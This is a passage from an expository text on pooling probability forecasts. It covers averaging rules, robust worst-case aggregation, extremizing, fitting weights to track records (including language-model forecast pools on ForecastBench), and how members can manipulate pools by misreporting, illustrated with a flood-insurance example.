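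In Simon M's first run, the geometric mean of the "yes" probabilities, without rescaling, scored better than the geometric mean of odds (0.114 against 0.116). This needs an explanation, because averaging probabilities this way can leave some probability unassigned.

Leaving out the rescaling always lowers the probability of "yes" unless everyone agrees. For the earlier rain forecasts of 80% and 99%, it lowered the pooled probability from 95.2% to 89%. Metaculus forecasters tended to overestimate the chance of "yes", so lowering the pooled forecasts corrected some of that error. They overestimated perhaps because many questions asked whether some much-discussed but unlikely event would happen.

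Sevilla checked this by having the rule pool the probabilities of "no" instead, which raises every forecast for "yes". On about 860 questions, this version did markedly worse. Reversing the questions does not affect the three rules in the table. When Sevilla later repeated the original comparison, the plain geometric mean no longer came out ahead, and Sevilla stopped recommending it even for Metaculus.

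An agent should therefore not copy this rule. If it knows that its members overestimate "yes", it can correct for that openly. Otherwise, the rule could easily make the forecasts worse. With the flood policy, for instance, the rule would always give a lower risk than the logarithmic pool.

### Medians and outliers in recent evidence

The most recent evidence on human crowds favours the median over the mean. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the winning team in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They took the first thirty forecasts on each yes-or-no question from the last three seasons, provided that all thirty arrived within two weeks. The median generally had a better Brier score than the mean, including when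 they loosened or tightened the rules for who counted as an active forecaster.

Karvetski and colleagues attribute the result to outliers, and another of their findings fits this account. Discarding weak forecasts, identified by the quality of their written explanations, did little for the median because those forecasts already barely affected it. But they did not test an average of log odds, so the evidence for that rule on human crowds still comes mainly from the older comparisons. The 2014 study by Satopää and colleagues drew on the same tournament, so it and the 2026 study are not fully independent. The choice can matter even less among language models. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), ten pooled forecasts scored 0.1140 with the mean and 0.1138 with the median.

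According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Samotsvety, a small team of successful forecasters, combines the two approaches by trimming the extreme reports and then taking the geometric mean of odds. This protects against a careless near-zero report while still letting the remaining low reports count, but it also discards any extreme report based on real knowledge. Ana and Ben can't use this method, because trimming the highest and lowest of two forecasts leaves nothing.

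The philosopher Toby Ord objected to Sevilla's default because a good average score is not quite what an acting agent needs. Suppose an agent can take 10 for certain or a gamble that pays 500 if it succeeds, and two experts put the chance of success at 10% and 0.1%. The mean is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25. The geometric mean of odds gives 1%, which makes it worth about 5. Ord thinks the agent should gamble, because there is a fair chance that the first expert is right. His argument is good if one of the experts is right and the agent can't tell which, but weaker if the second expert's low number reflects evidence that the first has not seen.

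Ord also points out that the right average depends on the quantity the agent cares about. Suppose Ana and Ben each think their probability of a major flood applies every season. Ana then expects to wait 100 seasons for one, and Ben expects to wait 2.5. If each is equally likely to be right, the expected wait is about 51 seasons. But an agent that treated the linear pool's 0.205 as a fixed risk per season would expect to wait only about five. The 0.205 is correct for next season's insurance but wrong for planning a levee, because each season without a flood would make Ana's view more credible.

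### Limiting the worst case

Results from other crowds may not carry over to a new group. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) introduced a different approach, which is to look for rules that do tolerably well for every group of a certain kind.

An agent without a track record can judge a pooling rule by comparing it with an imaginary forecaster who sees all the members' evidence and knows exactly how reliable it is. If this forecaster would give 0.30 and the pool gives 0.20, the pool's expected Brier score is worse by the square of the difference, or 0.01. Averaging this extra loss over everything the members might have seen gives the pool's expected extra loss for one kind of group. The rule's regret is the largest expected extra loss among all the kinds of group the agent considers possible. Always forecasting 0.50 keeps regret to 0.25 or less, so any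 rule worth using must have lower regret than that.

If the evidence is unrestricted, no rule can guarantee low regret. Suppose an event happens exactly when two fair coins match, and Ana sees one coin and Ben the other. Both always report 0.50, although anyone who saw both coins would know whether the event happened. The agent always receives the same two numbers, so it can do no better than forecast 0.50, and its regret under squared error is 0.25.

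Useful guarantees require an assumption about how the members' evidence is related. Suppose one member has seen everything the other has, and perhaps more, but the agent doesn't know which member that is. The mean then has a worst-case regret of 0.0625. This occurs when one member knows nothing and says 0.50 while the other knows the answer and says 0 or 1, so the mean is always 0.25 away from the truth. Following whichever forecast is further from 0.50 is worse, with a regret of at least 0.071, because the less-informed member sometimes gives the more extreme forecast.

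Arieli and colleagues found the lowest possible regret in this situation, about 0.0225, and a rule that achieves it. The rule is a weighted average in which a report of x gets a weight proportional to 1/[x(1 − x)], so reports near zero or one count for more. If the two reports are more than 0.4 apart, the rule uses the square roots of those weights. The remaining regret comes from cases where the agent can't tell which member to believe. If one member says 0.19 and the other 0.81, and either could be the better informed, the agent can do no better than say 0.50, which is off by 0.31 in either case.

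For Ana and Ben, this rule gives a probability of 0.025 for a major flood. However, a small change in one report can make the result jump, which is awkward for an agent that must act on it. If Ben raised his report from 0.40 to 0.42, the reports would be more than 0.4 apart and the result would rise to 0.079. The definition of regret does not penalise such jumps.

### Guessing the prior

Arieli and colleagues also consider two members whose evidence is independent given the outcome. An agent that knew the members' prior could get exactly the right answer by multiplying their forecasts and correcting for the prior. For an agent that doesn't know the prior, they suggest using the average of the two reports as a guess. The regret is then 0.0260, and they prove that no rule can get below about 0.0225. When the two reports are within 0.4 of each other, the formula simplifies to the same weighted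 average as before, so Ana and Ben again get 0.025.

The flood example shows that such a guarantee allows a large error in a single case. The rule uses a guessed prior of 0.205, but Ana and Ben's prior, taken from the river's record, was 0.02. With their prior, the correct probability of a major flood is about 0.25, ten times the rule's answer. The guarantee still holds because regret is an average over everything the members might report. If Ben's forecasts are right on average, he can say 0.40 in at most one season in twenty, so an error in those seasons adds little to the average. But those are the seasons that matter to the fund. Asking Ana and Ben for their prior would be much better than guessing it.

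Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, make the agent's problem harder. In the earlier model of separate evidence, enough evidence would reveal for certain whether the event will happen. They assume instead that evidence can reveal only a hidden condition that affects the event's probability, such as whether the ground is waterlogged when the event is a flood. The agent knows neither the prior nor the event's probability under each condition. The rule that guesses the prior then has a regret of 0.0311, and the mean's regret is still 0.0625.

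Their own rule, which is simpler than the ones it replaces, multiplies each member's log odds by 0.585 and adds the results. The weights total 1.17, between the logarithmic pool's 1 and the multiplicative pool's 2, so the rule is a slightly extremized logarithmic pool. Its regret is 0.0255, close to the lower bound of 0.0234 that they prove for any rule. It combines Ana's and Ben's forecasts into a probability of 0.051 for a major flood.

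An example from the paper shows why the weights fall between those totals. Suppose the prior is 0.80, or odds of 4, and two members with independent evidence each report odds of 8. Each has found evidence that doubles the odds, so the correct answer is 16, or 94%. Multiplying the reports gives 64, or 98.5%, because it counts the prior twice. The logarithmic pool leaves the odds at 8, or 89%, because it counts only one member's evidence. A weight of 0.585 on each report gives 92%.

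Overconfidence among members can lower the right weights again. Tammet and colleagues show that, with independent evidence and an even prior, if every report exaggerates its log odds by a factor k, giving each a weight of 1/k corrects this exactly. If two people both double their log odds, the right weight for each is 0.5, which is the plain logarithmic pool. An agent that has never scored its members can't know whether they exaggerate, so it can't be sure that 0.585 is better than 0.5.

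Asking more people does not remove the need for a prior. Suppose three quarters of a large crowd say 75% and the rest say 25%. Arieli and colleagues show that this can happen if the prior was 50% and the event will occur, or if the prior was 70% and it won't. They extend the example to prove that the lowest regret any rule can guarantee approaches 0.25 as the number of independent forecasters grows. The imaginary forecaster learns the answer from such a crowd, while the agent may learn nothing. However, their lower bound on the regret only rises above zero at around a thousand forecasters, so it is uninformative for a committee of ten.

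### What calibration can add

An agent may have reason to trust its forecasters' numbers without knowing how informative those numbers are. A forecaster is calibrated if events they assign a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. In *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, Guo, Li and Mu (2026) ask what an agent can do if it knows only that all its forecasters are calibrated.

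In their main example, two forecasters predict rain over a long period. The first says 1/3 for the first two thirds of the days and 2/3 for the rest. The second says 2/3 for the first third and 1/3 afterwards:

| Days | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Actual frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Middle third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Last third | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

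The last column follows from calibration alone. Each forecaster says 2/3 in only one of the three periods, so it must rain on two thirds of the days in that period. The first forecaster says 1/3 throughout the first two periods, which is calibrated only if it never rains in the middle one. Every averaging rule gives 1/3 when both forecasters say 1/3, and the linear and logarithmic pools both give 1/2 on the other days, so neither pool is calibrated even though both forecasters are.

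Calibration rarely determines the probabilities this precisely. Guo and colleagues therefore have the agent choose the action with the best guaranteed payoff across all the probabilities that calibration allows. They show that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find this action, and that the guarantee is at least as good as that from following the best single forecaster, apart from any error in calibration. The agent can learn the policy without seeing outcomes if the pattern of reports is stable over time, but it needs to see many reports. One season of forecasts from Ana and Ben is too little to show a pattern, and if they repeated the same numbers every season, at least one of them would not be calibrated.

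Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, go further and build a new forecaster that is itself calibrated. Suppose there are three equally likely weather conditions. One forecaster says 0.3 in the first two and 0.7 in the third, and another says 0.1 in the first and 0.6 in the other two. The agent can work out that the event's probabilities in the three conditions are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, which is more information than either forecaster gave. To do this, the agent must know how common each condition is and what each forecaster says in it. A hospital with years of records might know this, but a new fund wouldn't.

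Old forecasts can also help when nobody recorded the outcomes. If one calibrated member has seen everything the other has, the better-informed member's forecasts will be more spread out. Chen and colleagues note that an agent that knows how often each member gives each forecast can identify the better-informed member and follow them with no regret.

### Defaults

The choice of default depends mostly on what the agent can find out about the members' evidence. These defaults are for a fund that wants its pool to be accurate. If the fund wants the pool to represent its members fairly, comparing scores isn't enough to choose a rule.

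| What the agent knows | Default | How sure it can be |
|---|---|---|
| Members use rival models, exactly one of which applies | Mean, weighted by each model's chance of being the right one | Very sure, since this follows from the rules of probability |
| One identified member has seen all the evidence | That member's forecast | Very sure, if the member reasons well |
| Members have separate evidence and a known shared prior | Product of the forecasts, corrected for the prior | Sure, if the evidence really is independent |
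| All reports are between 10% and 90% | Mean, median or geometric mean of odds | Fairly sure that the choice matters little, unless the results fall on both sides of a decision threshold |
| Several careful forecasters, some with extreme reports | Geometric mean of odds | Moderately sure; it won the comparisons described here, by small margins |
| Several forecasters, some of them careless | Median | Moderately sure that it beats the mean; less sure that it beats trimming followed by the geometric mean of odds |
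| Two forecasters with separate evidence and an unknown prior | Log odds with weights of 0.585 | Not very sure; the guarantee covers the average loss, and a single forecast can be far off |
| Nothing about the evidence | Geometric mean of odds, after checking any report near zero or one | Not sure, because no rule has a useful guarantee |

If the agent knows nothing about Ana's and Ben's evidence, the last row applies and it declines the policy. It should be ready to change that decision, because it would buy under the mean, and also under the corrected product if Ana and Ben had started from the river's record and then seen independent evidence. Asking them whether they did takes a few minutes, and the answer matters more than any difference in score between the averaging rules.

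## Fitting weights and sharpness to a track record

Suppose the fund has run for several years, and the agent has a file of yes-or-no questions with Ana's forecast, Ben's forecast and the answer for each. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) distinguish pooling methods that suit any group, such as simple averaging, from customised methods, such as weighted averaging, that need data on past performance. The file provides this data, so the agent can use the customised methods.

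A track record can reveal three faults in a pool. One member may forecast better than the other. Both may err in the same direction, for example by overestimating the chance of "yes". And the pool may be too cautious, with forecasts too close to the middle. One formula can correct all three:

log odds of the group = b + w₁ × (Ana's log odds) + w₂ × (Ben's log odds)

The ratio of the weights reflects skill. The constant b shifts every forecast the same way to correct a shared bias. The total of the weights sets the pool's sharpness, meaning how far its forecasts spread from their average. The pool is logarithmic if b is zero and the weights total one. A total above one extremizes the pool, and a total below one pulls it towards one half.

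### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are too cautious

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and not sharp enough, unless the forecasts are always the same or one has all the weight. For example, a river floods in half of all seasons, and two forecasters each read a different gauge. The readings are independent given whether a flood is coming. Each forecaster gives a flood probability of 0.80 after a high reading and 0.20 after a low one, and each is calibrated.

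| Reports | Share of seasons | Linear pool | Actual frequency of floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 0.80 | 34% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| One says 0.80, the other 0.20 | 32% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both say 0.20 | 34% | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The general result has a short proof. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecast p is calibrated, the average of p × y equals the average of p², because y averages 0.80 whenever p is 0.80, and so on. Let P be the linear pool of two calibrated forecasts, with weights w and 1 − w. The average of P × y is then w times the average of p₁² plus (1 − w) times the average of p₂². But the average of P² is smaller than this by

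w(1 − w) × the average of (p₁ − p₂)².

A calibrated pool would have no such gap, which is possible only if the two forecasters always agree. In the table the gap is 0.25 × 0.115, or 0.029. Satopää and Ungar (2015) make the same point in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*: a weighted average of differing forecasts isn't consistent with any set of information, even if each forecast is.

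Random error makes the linear pool even more underconfident. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) explains that the probability scale is compressed at its ends, so errors there push the average towards one half. Suppose the right probability is 0.95, and two forecasters miss it by equal amounts in log odds, giving 0.988 and 0.809. The mean of their probabilities is 0.90, while averaging their log odds gives 0.95. The logarithmic pool largely avoids this problem, but it is also underconfident when members have separate evidence.

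### How much to extremize

In most groups, members share some evidence and hold some separately. Suppose Ana and Ben both began with a probability of 0.10 for a major flood, or odds of 1/9. Both read a report that doubles the odds. Each then learns a different, independent fact that triples them. Both now have odds of 6/9 and forecast 0.40, so any average of their forecasts is 0.40. All the evidence together gives odds of 1/9 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 2, or a probability of 0.67.

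In log odds, each member moved by ln 6, or 1.79, and the group should move by ln 18, or 2.89, which is 1.61 times as far. A comment in *aggregating forecasts* gives the reason. The group should count the shared evidence once and everyone's separate evidence in full, but an average of two people's log odds counts only half of what each knows separately. For n members who each owe a share r of their movement to separate evidence, the extremizing factor is

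a = 1 + (n − 1)r.

The factor is 1 if everyone has the same evidence and n if all the evidence is separate. Ten people need a factor of 1.9 even if only a tenth of each person's evidence is separate. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar develop a fuller model of overlapping information in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, where the right amount of extremizing also depends on how diverse the information is. The comment adds that people often overrate their private information, in which case the plain average may be about right.

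The formula measures movement away from the prior, but extremizing usually means moving away from one half. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* points out that moving away from the prior is more precise. In the flood example, the prior matters as much here as it did for the multiplicative pool. Doubling the average of Ana's and Ben's log odds gives a major flood a probability of 0.007 if the agent measures from one half, but 0.248 if it measures from the river's record of 0.02. To extremize away from a prior using the formula at the start of this section, the agent sets b to (1 − a) times the prior's log odds.

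### The Good Judgment Project's factor and its limits

The best-known extremizing rule comes from Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*. It averages the members' log odds, multiplies the result by a factor *a*, and converts it back to a probability. According to *aggregating forecasts*, the values of *a* with the best Brier scores ranged from 1.161 to 3.921. The rule also beat several more elaborate methods, even though the real forecasts did not fit its statistical assumptions.

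The data came from the Good Judgment Project, which also found that extremizing its own crowd's forecasts improved them. The fitted range is evidence about those forecasters, and other groups can't assume it suits them. For Ana and Ben, a factor of 1.161 puts the probability of a major flood at 0.052, while a factor of 3.921 puts it at about 1 in 18,000.

A sharpening factor that worked in the past can make forecasts worse once forecasters become more confident. Suppose a group's log odds are all half what they should be, so it says 0.67 when the right probability is 0.80. Multiplying the log odds by 2 corrects this and improves the expected Brier score by 0.018. If the members then notice their caution and start saying 0.80 themselves, the same factor turns 0.80 into 0.94 and worsens the expected score by 0.020. Brier scores here again count only the "yes" side.

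Something like this probably happened on Metaculus, whose community lost most of its underconfidence after 2020. A factor fitted to the older questions would have been too large for the newer ones. Metaculus forecasters can also see the community's forecast, so their own forecasts already reflect some of what others know. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the more general worry that the factor is another parameter to tune, so the factor that looks best in hindsight may not do as well on new questions.

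### Updating the weights after each question

The agent can start with equal weights and adjust them whenever a question resolves, instead of fitting them once. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that, if the pool matches the scoring rule, the pool's score is a concave function of the weights, so any local maximum is a global maximum. The agent can use online gradient descent, which moves the weights a small step in the direction that would have improved the latest score.

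With the three-outcome Brier score and a step size of 0.1, a linear pool that starts with equal weights for Ana and Ben raises Ana's weight from 0.50 to 0.52 if there is no flood and lowers it to 0.44 if there is a major flood. Multiplying each weight by the probability that member gave the outcome would change the weights much more, leaving Ana with 0.02 after a major flood.

This method has a "no regret" guarantee, which means that the agent's average regret per question approaches zero as questions accumulate. Regret here is how far the agent's total score falls short of what the best fixed weights, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. It differs from the regret used earlier to judge rules without a track record. The comparison is with the best weighted pool, which may be much better than the best member.

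For bounded scores, Neyman and Roughgarden show that total regret grows no faster than the square root of T, the number of questions. For two members and the Brier score, their bound is about 8.5√T. This guarantees little to a small fund, whose average regret after 100 questions could still be 0.85 on a score with a range of 2. The bound on average regret falls to 0.1 only after about 7,200 questions. The bound allows for an adversary who picks every forecast and outcome, so regret on ordinary records should be lower.

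The log score has no lower limit, which makes weights for a logarithmic pool hard to learn. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, give an example, shown here with 100 questions. The agent begins with equal weights. On the first question, Ana gives the actual outcome a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ and Ben gives it 0.5. The logarithmic pool gives it about e⁻⁵⁰, so the agent loses 50 points while Ben loses 0.7. If Ben is then perfect on the other 99 questions, the agent can't make up the difference, and its average regret stays near 0.5. A longer record doesn't help, because Ana's first probability could be smaller still. The linear pool would have lost only 1.4 points on the first question, because it would have kept half of Ben's probability.

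They solve this by assuming that the members are calibrated. A calibrated forecaster hardly ever sees something happen after giving it a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. Under this assumption, a related algorithm keeps expected regret within a constant multiple of √T × log T, so average regret again approaches zero. The guarantee still holds if members are only roughly calibrated, as long as nobody understates a probability by more than some fixed factor. The agent must also choose the weights before it sees the forecasts. Otherwise it could set the pooled probability of a major flood anywhere between Ana's 0.01 and Ben's 0.40 by picking suitable weights.

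### Fitted pools of language models

Language models can answer thousands of questions, so they supply the long track records that human groups usually lack. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether two weaker models could together match a stronger one. They used forecasts made between July 2024 and June 2026 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions from prediction markets, forecasting sites and public datasets.

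The researchers sorted 70 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, into 16 overlapping groups in which every model had answered the same 1,000 or more yes-or-no questions. In each group they set aside the model with the best Brier score and pooled every pair of the others, for a total of 1,121 pairs. They fitted each pair's weights on half of the questions, without requiring the weights to sum to one, and tested them on the other half.

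| Rule | Groups where some pair matched or beat the best model | Pairs that did so | Pairs that matched or beat both their members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted linear | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Fitted log odds | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Plain mean | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Plain mean of log odds | 8 of 16 | 4.6% | 61.5% |

The first column makes all four rules look better than they are. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, and the researchers picked the best pair by its test score, so some won by luck. The share of all pairs is a fairer measure. Some of the gains were still large. In another comparison, on at least 4,000 shared questions, the best single model in one group, Claude 3 Opus, scored 0.177. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, which each scored worse alone, together scored 0.148 with the fitted linear pool and 0.170 with fitted log odds.

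The fitted weights suggest that much of this gain came from cutting every "yes" probability by about a third, which helps if the models overestimate "yes". The weights in that linear pool were 0.52 and 0.14, which total only 0.66, so when both models gave 90%, the pool gave about 60%. The fitted log-odds rule could not make this correction because it had no constant b. The table therefore doesn't show that linear pooling suits language models better.

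Peng and colleagues checked whether recalibration alone could explain the gains. They corrected each weaker model separately by multiplying its log odds by a factor and adding a constant. The best corrected model matched the group's best model in 7 of the 16 groups, but the best pair in only 2. So pooling improved the forecasts more than correcting each model's own bias did, though a log-odds pool with a constant would have been a more informative comparison.

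Newer models seem to need less correction. The weights of the best linear pair add up to between 0.99 and 1.06 in the seven groups with the most recent models, and to between 0.66 and 0.80 in the other nine, which include the five groups where pooling helped most. In the group that includes GPT-5.4, the best single model scored 0.155 and the best log-odds pair scored 0.157. The groups also answered different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

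Extremizing does poorly in these data. The weights of the best fitted log-odds pair total more than 1.1 in only two of the 16 groups, and only those two totals reach the range that Satopää and colleagues found for people. In seven groups the total is below one, so the fitted rule made the forecasts less extreme. The study also tested a fixed rule that gives each model's log odds a weight of 0.56, for a total of 1.12. This rule matched or beat both members in 605 pairs, compared with 689 for the plain mean of log odds.

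Adding models helped little. The fitted linear pool matched the best model in 11 groups with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five. Gains were greater in finance, where the best single models scored between 0.210 and 0.247, than in politics, where their scores of 0.075 to 0.111 left less room to improve.

### Weights from wagers

Fixed weights treat a model as equally good on every question. Luo and colleagues instead let a model's wager, and so its weight, vary from question to question. The payout to a model is

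wager × (its score − the others' score − c × wager),

where c is a constant and the others' score is, in one version, the wager-weighted average of their scores. The term with c makes large wagers costly. The best wager is therefore the model's expected lead over the others divided by 2c, or zero if it expects to do worse. A model that expects twice the lead should wager twice as much. The next section takes up whether such payments also keep reports honest.

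Each model learns from its own payouts how much to wager. The language model is left unchanged, and a small network learns to read its internal state and choose the stake. The tests used four models with seven to nine billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one test, several copies of a medical model answered each question, and one copy, chosen at random each time, received the abstract of a relevant research paper. With four copies, equal weights gave 71.7% accuracy and wagers gave 87.0%. With eight copies, equal weights fell to 67.2%, because a larger share of the copies lacked the abstract, while wagers stayed at 87.1%. A method that trained one network on all the models' internal states did about as well, with 87.8% accuracy with both four and eight copies.

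When four different models answered the same questions without extra information, the gains were smaller. On medical exam questions, wagers gave 81.2%, compared with 76.5% for equal weights and 79.8% for the best single model. On a general-knowledge test, wagers gave 86.8%, below the best single model's 87.2%.

The one forecasting test used synthetic questions on which the right evidence often made a model less confident. Weighting models by their confidence did worse than weighting them equally, while weighting them by wagers did much better. An agent should be wary of giving Ana more weight just because her forecast of 0.01 is more confident than Ben's 0.40. However, the test is quite different from real forecasting, and none of the models was near the frontier.

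### Correlated errors and human crowds

Models that learned from much the same text tend to make the same mistakes, and pooling cannot remove mistakes that every member shares. Suppose n forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The average squared error of their mean, as a fraction of one forecaster's, is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

If the correlation ρ between forecasters' errors is 0.8, averaging two forecasters reduces the squared error to 0.90 of one forecaster's, averaging ten reduces it to 0.82, and no number can reduce it below 0.80. If ρ is 0.3, two are enough to reach 0.65. A weaker model can therefore be the better one to add. If its squared error is 20% larger than the first model's, but the correlation between their errors is only 0.3, averaging the two reduces the squared error to 0.71 of the first model's.

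Two other 2026 studies that Peng and colleagues review fit this account. Aitchison and colleagues found that frontier models' forecasts can be highly correlated, and that somewhat weaker but more varied models can add a lot. Jeddi and colleagues found that more accurate models' forecasts follow those of human crowds more closely. If so, adding people to a pool of good models may help less than one would expect from the number of forecasters.

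Schoenegger and colleagues reported in 2024 that the median forecast of twelve language models was about as accurate as a human forecasting crowd. Models have improved greatly since, so a pool of current ones would probably do better, but how much better depends on how similar their errors have become. Fitting can also improve on the median. In a third 2026 study in the same review, Douven pooled fifteen models and found that learned rules beat both the individual models and the classical pools.

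### A procedure for fitting a pool

The agent first needs enough resolved questions. By the test used to compare two pooling rules, it takes about 16p(1 − p)/d² independent questions, each with probability p, to distinguish a forecaster who is exactly right from one who is off by d. If p is 0.30 and d is 20 percentage points, that is 84 questions. If one forecaster is off by 10 points and the other by 20, it takes about 190. It takes about 144 to show that a sharpening factor of 2 improves a pool that gives 0.67 when the correct probability is 0.80.

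A sensible minimum is therefore about 100 resolved questions, with ten questions about the same storm counting as little more than one. Until it reaches that minimum, the agent should keep equal weights and not extremize. At one flood question a season, that would take a century, so the agent should also ask Ana and Ben about related events that resolve quickly, such as whether the river will pass a given mark each month.

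The agent should then fit as few parameters as possible. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) notes that complex models need more data than human experts usually supply, and that simple averages usually beat such models. The agent can reasonably start with one extremizing factor for the whole group, then add one constant for shared bias, and then separate weights.

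Next, the agent shrinks what it has fitted towards the default. With n resolved questions and m members, a simple rule is

weight used = (n × fitted weight + 200 × 1/m) / (n + 200).

If fitting to 100 questions gives Ben a weight of 0.80, the agent uses 0.60. The logarithmic pool then gives a major flood a probability of 0.112, compared with 0.225 with the fitted weight and 0.076 with equal weights. This is barely high enough for the agent to buy the policy, so it should check whether a slightly different amount of shrinkage would change the decision. The 200 in the shrinkage rule is a starting point, and testing can improve it. The same rule shrinks an extremizing factor towards 1.

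Finally, the agent tests the fitted rule on questions it did not use for fitting. It should fit on older questions and test on newer ones, because a random split can hide a change such as the one on Metaculus. Related questions should go on the same side of the split. The agent should compare the fitted rule with the equal-weight pool. In the study by Peng and colleagues, fitted log-odds weights did no better than equal weights for 23% of pairs, even with at least 500 training questions per group.

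| Sign of overfitting | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The gain over equal weights is large on the old questions and small or negative on the new ones | Shrink further, or return to equal weights |
| The weights change greatly when the agent refits them on a different half of the record | Fit fewer numbers |
| A member's weight is close to zero or one after a few dozen questions | Keep equal weights until the record is longer |
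| One or two questions account for most of the gain in log score | Refit without them and compare |
| The extremizing factor is well above what the members' separate evidence could justify | Check for a shared bias, and ask what evidence the members have in common |

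## Limiting manipulation by the people who report

Fitted weights help only if Ana and Ben keep reporting what they believe, and both have a reason not to. By Ana's probabilities, buying the flood policy costs the fund $9,000 more than going without it, while by Ben's it costs $30,000 less. Either could lie without being selfish, since each may think a false report would protect the money they share.

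### How far one false report moves each pool

Ana might cut her probability of a major flood from 0.01 to 0.0001 and move the difference to a minor flood. Or Ben might raise his from 0.40 to 0.90 and shrink his other two probabilities in proportion. The table gives the pooled probability of a major flood when only one of them lies.

| Pool | Both honest | Ana reports 0.0001 | Ben reports 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
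| Linear | 0.205 | 0.200 | 0.455 |
| Power pool, α = 0.5 | 0.147 | 0.116 | 0.391 |
| Logarithmic | 0.076 | 0.008 | 0.233 |
| Multiplicative, corrected for the river's record | 0.246 | 0.003 | 0.815 |

The policy is worth buying when the pooled probability is above 0.10. So Ben's lie makes the agent buy under the logarithmic pool, and Ana's lie stops it from buying under the multiplicative pool. Ben doesn't need to report 0.90, because the logarithmic pool passes 0.10 once he reports 0.55.

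Under the linear pool, a member with weight w who changes a report from p to p′ moves the pooled probability by w(p′ − p), which can never exceed w. Ben, for example, can't raise the pool above 0.505. But his weight of 0.5 still lets him make the pool match his own beliefs of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. He can do this by reporting 0.10, 0.11 and 0.79, which is averaged with Ana's honest report. Ana can't do the same, because she would have to give "no flood" a probability of 1.30.

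The logarithmic pool has no such cap. If a member multiplies their reported odds between two outcomes by some factor, the pooled odds are multiplied by that factor raised to the power of the member's weight. This factor has no upper limit, so anyone with a weight above zero can push a pooled probability as close to zero or one as they want, though a member with a smaller weight needs a more extreme report to do it.

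A member who knows the other reports can also make the logarithmic pool exactly equal a forecast of their choice. Suppose the weights are equal and Ana reports honestly. Ben can make the pool equal his true forecast if he squares each of his probabilities, divides by Ana's and rescales, which gives a report of 0.017, 0.007 and 0.976. If Ben is honest instead, Ana can make the pool equal her own forecast by reporting 0.952, 0.048 and 0.00015.

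If both try this, whoever dislikes the agent's decision can reverse it with a more extreme report, as long as nobody reports a zero. Ana could stop these reversals by vetoing a major flood, which means giving it a probability of zero. Ben's only effective reply would be to give zero to the other two outcomes, which would leave the pool undefined.

### Why no pool is safe beyond a single question

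Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, show that a better pooling formula can't eliminate manipulation. They say a member can manipulate the group's probability of an event if a false report would move it towards the member's own probability, with everyone else's reports held fixed. A pool is non-manipulable if no member can ever do this for any event.

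Their theorem applies when the group needs probabilities for more than just one event and its opposite, as it does with three outcomes. No pool can then be non-manipulable, consensus-preserving (another name for unanimity-preserving) and non-dictatorial, though a pool can have any two of these properties. Always copying Ana's forecast is non-manipulable and preserves consensus, but it makes her a dictator. Always announcing the river's historical record is non-manipulable and has no dictator, but it doesn't preserve consensus. Averaging preserves consensus and has no dictator, but members can manipulate it.

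The proof begins by showing that a non-manipulable pool must set the group's probability for each event using only the probabilities people report for that event. Suppose Ben could change the group's probability of a major flood by altering what he reports for the other two outcomes, while still reporting 0.40 for the flood. If the change moved the group towards 0.40, Ben could manipulate the pool by misreporting the other two outcomes. If it moved the group away from 0.40, a person who sincerely held the altered opinions could manipulate the pool by reporting Ben's original ones.

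Under the logarithmic pool, a person can change the pooled probability of one outcome by misreporting only the others. If Ben reports 0.01 for no flood, 0.59 for a minor flood and his honest 0.40 for a major one, the pooled probability of a major flood rises from 0.076 to 0.163. The agent then buys the policy, and Ben can truthfully say that he gave his real opinion about major floods.

When there are three or more outcomes, a pool that works event by event and preserves consensus must be linear. This follows from the theorem of Aczél, Wagner and McConway that also singled out linear pools for marginalization consistency.

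A linear pool can be manipulated unless one member has all the weight, which makes that member a dictator. In a non-manipulable pool, the group's probability can't change when a member switches to agreeing with it. If it did change, a member who sincerely held the group's original number could restore it by giving their earlier report instead. For example, if Ben switches from 0.40 to the linear pool's 0.205, the pool drops to about 0.108. If he truly believed 0.205, he would do better to report 0.40.

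Weakening the consensus requirement doesn't help much. Dietrich and List note that the theorem still holds if the pool has to preserve consensus only when all members are certain about everything.

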